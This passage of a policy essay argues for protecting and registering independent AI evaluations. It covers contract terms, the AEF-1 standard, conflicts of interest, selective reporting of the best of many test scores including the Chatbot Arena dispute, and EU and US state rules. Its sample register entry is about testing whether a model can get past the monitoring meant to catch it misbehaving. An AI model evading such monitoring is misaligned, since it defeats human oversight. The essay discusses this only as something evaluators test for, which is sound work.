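Most AI evaluators don't belong to a university, so their contracts can't include a university's promise to defend its researchers. The nearest substitute is a clause in which the developer promises not to sue over a report that has gone through the agreed review. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for "reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation", along with funding that continues after an unflattering report. Evaluators could also pool money for legal costs, as doctors do through the organisation that provided Olivieri's lawyers. The pool would need to be large, because an AI developer could claim far more for a lost trade secret than the Immune Response Corporation demanded from Kahn and his university.

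Funding for the evaluations themselves raises the same problem. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading developers pool their contributions in an AI Assessment Fund, so that no evaluator depends on money from the company it is testing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would get the fund started. Pooling makes an evaluator's payment depend less on any one report. But if the developers also choose who gets the money, an evaluator known for harsh reports could lose funding from all of them at once.

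### AEF-1 and collective refusal by evaluators

A sponsor couldn't escape the journals' rule by hiring a more compliant organisation to run the trial. A rule for AI evaluations would be as hard to escape only if whoever set it controlled something that developers want and can't get by hiring a more compliant evaluator.

Evaluators already have a common standard, *AEF-1*, which sets out the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It dates from 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can complete for each report. The Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as early adopters, and links to a Transluce evaluation on mental health, METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio's principles.

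*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 unfavorably with the conflict of interest rules of medical journals. The standard is about 19 pages long, but its employment question covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. METR could therefore truthfully answer "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic, even though one team member had been discussing a job there. METR disclosed those discussions elsewhere in the report, so the problem is more with the question than with METR's conduct, and a longer period would fix it.

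Bak-Coleman's point about competitors is also sound. AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it.

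His most serious objection is that an evaluator may go easy on a developer to be invited back, and a checklist can't do much about that. An agreement signed before the first test and covering every major model for two or three years would help more, because the evaluator would no longer lose its next job over one harsh report. The developer could still refuse to renew the agreement.

Adopting the standard for one report also doesn't commit an evaluator to good terms for the next one. METR used the AEF-1 checklist for its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, but five weeks later it published the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, which OpenAI had to approve. Transluce's chief executive signed the Forum's September letter in a personal capacity, and by November Transluce had accepted terms at OpenAI that fell short of the letter on access and redaction.

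Both organisations may have been right to accept, since the public learned more than it would have if they had refused. But their decisions show that a shared position is weak when each member gains by making an exception. The Forum has only twelve member organisations (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*), and a developer can hire a consulting firm outside it. Competition law might also limit how far rival evaluators can agree to refuse the same customer.

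The Forum's members do have credibility. An evaluation by a little-known firm does less to reassure the public, so a recognised label could be worth having to a developer even if a cheaper evaluator is available. The label would work best if it depended on the contract, and if evaluators couldn't use it for any report that a developer had the power to approve.

### Conferences, insurers and large customers

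Academic conferences are the closest counterpart to medical journals, but they would probably achieve the least. They could require authors to disclose their access agreements, and could reject papers written under a clause requiring the developer's consent to publish. However, evaluators mostly publish on their own websites, often within days of a model's release, and developers don't need conference papers to sell their models.

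Insurers have a better motive, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that lacked an evaluation on decent terms, and it would not want a compliant evaluator that hid bad news. But it would have little reason to insist on publication, since it could ask for a confidential copy. Insurance also has ties to evaluation. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, signed the Forum's letter, and Bak-Coleman points out that he sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

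Large customers, such as governments, could put publication terms into their purchasing rules. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* describes a US budget office memo that requires federal agencies to make sure the AI models they use are accurate and ideologically neutral. It warns that agencies that rely on sellers' own tests only pass the problem along. Forum AI sells evaluations, so it would gain from a stricter rule, but its point is good. A buyer could accept only reports whose evaluator was free to publish, and the developer would have to agree to this before it knew the results, as sponsors did under the journals' rule. This wouldn't cover models that only the developer's staff use, and a buyer that badly wants the best model may not insist on the requirement for long.

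### Governments

The most direct way to address the problem of compliant evaluators is for governments that require evaluations to also decide whose evaluations count. Many governments are moving in this direction. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has also written guidance for evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Guidance alone won't stop a developer from choosing an evaluator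 who ignores it.

A law that requires audits but doesn't specify who may publish what could make matters worse. Developers would look for the cheapest and most accommodating auditor, and a new industry may grow to serve them, much as contract research organisations did for drug companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

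The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and provide funding, because developers currently select the firms that do outside assessments. If accreditation required the eight terms, or even just a contract without a consent clause, an evaluator that gave up its right to publish would lose the accreditation that made it worth hiring. But this would work only if a law or a very large customer required accreditation, because developers could otherwise ignore it.

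## Whether AI evaluations could be registered and their results reported by law

The eight contract terms help an evaluator publish a finished test, but they don't help others find out about tests that were started and dropped. Medicine addressed that gap by requiring sponsors to register their trials in advance and, later, to report the results. AI evaluation seems to have no equivalent yet, although a register would be simple to design.

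### What an entry would contain

The invented evaluation from the previous section, which starts on 11 January 2027, might have an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Developer's codename and the date of the version tested |
| Evaluator | Name, and who is paying |
| Start date | 11 January 2027 |
| Question | Can the model get past the monitoring meant to catch it misbehaving? |
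| Threshold | Yes, if it does so in more than 5% of attempts |
| Planned tests | 400 tasks in a simulated company network |
| Access terms | Model without safeguards, raw reasoning included, 7-day review, redaction for security and trade secrets |
| Results due | 22 February 2027 |

The evaluator would file the entry before getting access, and the developer would confirm it. They could amend the entry but not delete it, and the register would keep the old version, as ClinicalTrials.gov does.

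The threshold serves much the same purpose as a trial's primary outcome. If the model gets past the monitoring in 6% of attempts, the developer can't then claim that the threshold for concern was always 10%. The access terms help readers interpret a reassuring result, since a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence if the evaluator had only two days with the model.

Once the due date passes, readers can tell that results are missing. In METR's spring project, a company could leave without METR announcing that it had ever taken part. With a register, a reader might see five entries from February and four sets of results in May, with the fifth entry marked "developer withdrew, 20 April". She wouldn't know what the evaluator had found, if anything, and the company might have had a good reason to leave, but she would know enough to ask about it. A right to publish can't show her that results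 are missing, because it covers one evaluation at a time and the evaluator may have promised to keep the company's participation secret.

### Why the number of tests matters

A reader also needs to know how many tests a developer ran to get a published score. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each of which would answer 60% of a very large set of questions correctly. A real test has fewer questions, so each measured score varies by chance, say with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A single variant scores 60% on average, but the highest of the ten scores averages about 63%.

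This happens because every variant gets its own random error and the developer picks the luckiest. The chance that all ten land below the true value is only 1 in 1,024. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the expected gap between the best score and the truth depends on the number of tries:

| Variants tested | Expected gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
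| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

With ten variants, the gap is 1.54 × 2, or about 3 points. A rival with a better model, whose true score is 62%, would lose the comparison about two times in three if it tested that model only once.

The same arithmetic applies to tests for dangerous abilities, where the developer would prefer a low score. If a model counts as dangerous when it scores above 58%, a single test of these models would wrongly clear them about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten tests does so is 82%. Someone who sees only the test that cleared the model has no reason to doubt it, but if all ten were registered, she would know to look at the other nine.

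### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and AI companies advertise a high rank. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let companies test several variants privately and publish only their preferred variant's score. Between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

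They couldn't see the private scores, so they estimated the advantage in other ways. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. They also ran a simulation but report its gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

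LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. Finally, it argued that any company could test privately and that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model.

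The operators are probably right about the size of the effect. The margins of error on the identical copies were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if these are the usual 95% intervals. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 15 points too high, far less than 100. But a difference of 17 points was enough to pass four other models. Overlapping margins don't make the ranking reliable either, because a company will publish the higher of two scores even if they differ only by luck. It's fine to pick a variant that really is better, but outsiders can't tell how much of its score is luck unless they know how many others the company tried.

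Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their product.

The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that a company tested privately before release gets only a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. The new votes correct for luck because they test the model again. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. It has adopted a small version of a duty to report results, under which it will not stop testing a public model once it has started and will publish the score whatever it is.

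It doesn't apply to unreleased models, however, so companies can still test as many variants as the system can handle, get the results privately and withdraw any they like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many a company could test at once. Arena did neither, so readers still can't tell whether a model was the first variant the company tested or the twenty-seventh.

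Safety evaluators can't rely on new votes to correct a lucky result. An in-depth study can take an evaluator weeks, and usually nobody repeats it after release, so the error may never be corrected.

### Proposals to preregister AI evaluations

Researchers have begun to ask for *preregistration*, recording the plan for a test before running it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. To get full credit, a report must also say whether the developer recorded this in advance, either publicly or with "a credible third party". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies the idea to the people who build a test. Its checklist includes whether they published a plan, or filed one with a verifiable date, covering what the test would measure, how they would choose the tasks and what access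 to the model it would need.

Both proposals would make published reports more trustworthy. But they are standards for reports, so they would not apply to a developer that never publishes one. To cover unreported evaluations, a register would have to record each evaluation when it starts.

### Objections to a register

Evaluators often don't know in advance what they are looking for. A tester may notice something odd on the third day and spend the next two weeks on it, and holding her to the original plan would make her less useful. The register could therefore accept entries marked "exploratory", which would list a model, a start date and a due date but no threshold. She could follow any lead as long as she reported what she had done. If the developer later wanted to use her work as evidence that the model was below a danger threshold, somebody would need to register that question and test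 it separately.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that researchers can experiment freely and still commit to a fixed plan. (*P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.) The researchers first ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered a fixed plan for models that did not yet exist, including the rules for which ones would qualify. The first to qualify, Grok 4.20, served as the real test, and they labelled their work on the next five as exploratory. This was easier than a safety evaluation inside a company because they needed only ordinary access to released models, but it shows that a fixed plan can work in a field where models change every few months.

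A developer may also object that entries would reveal its unreleased models. A codename hides the product's name but not its existence, and a competitor could learn a good deal from seeing three biology evaluations start in the same week. The register could deal with this by accepting sealed entries. The evaluator would write the full entry and deposit it with a custodian, perhaps a government AI institute. The public would see only an entry number, the filing date, the due date and a *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing even one digit of the threshold would produce a different hash, so when the custodian opened the entry, anyone could check that nobody had altered it. (The file should include some random text, or a rival could guess likely entries and compare their hashes.)

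The custodian has to hold the file and open it on a fixed date. If the developer kept the only copies, it could seal ten entries with ten different thresholds and open only the one that fitted the result. The seal could end when the model goes on sale, or after a year if it never does. The register could still show immediately that a sealed evaluation had ended without results, and name the companies later. The delay is a real drawback because a year is a long time in AI, but American law lets a sponsor with a certificate delay trial results for up to two extra years.

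The third objection is that developers could train a model to pass a test once they know the plan. This is a good reason not to publish the questions, but an entry can describe a test only as "400 tasks, held by the evaluator". The public part of the entry would tell the developer little it hadn't already learned while negotiating access. The developer learns far more if it can watch the test, because the questions pass through its own computers. The EU's code of practice, described below, already bars developers that sign it from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test runs without permission.

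A register could also fill with useless entries, because developers run automated tests constantly during training. It would only need to cover every outside evaluation, plus any internal test that the developer means to cite as evidence of safety. Under that rule, a developer that wanted to cite the best of ten scores would have to register all ten tests beforehand. The FDA similarly requires companies to register the trials they intend to use in an application for approval.

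### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the part on safety. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

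The safety part of the code comes closer to requiring companies to report results than any of the American laws do. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The company must then send the EU's AI Office a report with all the evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Only national security laws can justify redactions. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office agrees that the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim version.

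This could in time give the AI Office something like the FDA's file on drug trials, but the public may see very little of it. The company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. It must also send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, if confidentiality terms allow it. The company may have no report to send for an evaluation it ended early, and the code doesn't require it to tell the AI Office when an evaluation begins. The deadline also depends on a release, so it may never apply to a model that only the company's staff use.

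### What American states require

California's SB 53 is a law that applies to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

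A developer could arguably satisfy the last requirement by writing that two outside groups had tested the model for three weeks. The law requires a summary of what they found only if their work was part of the developer's own risk assessment, and even then the developer writes the summary. The law doesn't require any outside evaluation. A summary that hid a bad result might break the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

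The law is better on redactions. A developer can remove trade secrets and security information from the report, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. It must also send summaries of the risks from models it uses internally to the state, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from public records requests.

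*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". One of the writers works for Transluce, which would benefit from that, but the text of the law supports the point.

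An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which CounselStack reproduces, was stricter. It required developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep the records while they deployed the model and for five years afterwards. It did not require them to publish the results, but it would have preserved the evidence. The legislature then repealed the article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law, which has no such requirement.

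DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that the governor signed the amendments in March 2026 and that they take effect on 1 January 2027. The text on the New York State Senate's website requires the same summaries as California's law, including the extent of third-party involvement. New York's financial regulator will enforce the law and, unlike its Californian counterpart, has broad power to make rules under it. It could perhaps use that power to specify what a summary of outside evaluations must contain, though a rule requiring full results would probably lead to a lawsuit.

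Illinois has gone further in one respect, with a law signed in July that will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Failing to publish can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and doesn't have to test the models.

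| | Must outsiders test the model? | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, with exceptions | All relevant results | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| California | No | Summaries of risks from internal use | The developer's summary of its risk assessments, and the extent of outside involvement |
| New York, from 2027 | No | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same as in California |
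| Illinois, audits from 2028 | No, but they must audit compliance | A redacted copy of the audit report | The same redacted copy, with a summary |

None of these rules would reveal to the public that an outside evaluation had begun and ended without a report. The state laws also may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, and DWT warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

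### What a duty to report would add

Illinois's 30-day deadline starts when the developer receives the audit report, whatever the auditor concluded, so the developer can't wait for a better result. A law on evaluations could set a similar deadline but count it from a date fixed in the register, since a developer that ends an evaluation early may never receive a report.

California and New York could get part of the benefit with a much smaller change. They could require each transparency report to list every outside evaluation of the model that had begun, with its start date, whether the evaluator finished, and where to read the results. Developers already have this information, and it reveals almost nothing about how a model works. The list would have shown that a company had silently withdrawn from a project like METR's if the company later sold the model, but not if it kept the model for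 internal use.

A full register would cost more, because somebody has to check the entries and penalise developers that don't report, which trial regulators have often failed to do. An AI register would have far fewer entries than a trial register, at least while there are only a handful of leading developers and a dozen or so established evaluators.

The EU could probably act first, since the AI Office already expects to receive the results and would only need notice when an evaluation starts. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. The Commission published it in July 2025, so on a two-year schedule the first review would be due in mid-2027.
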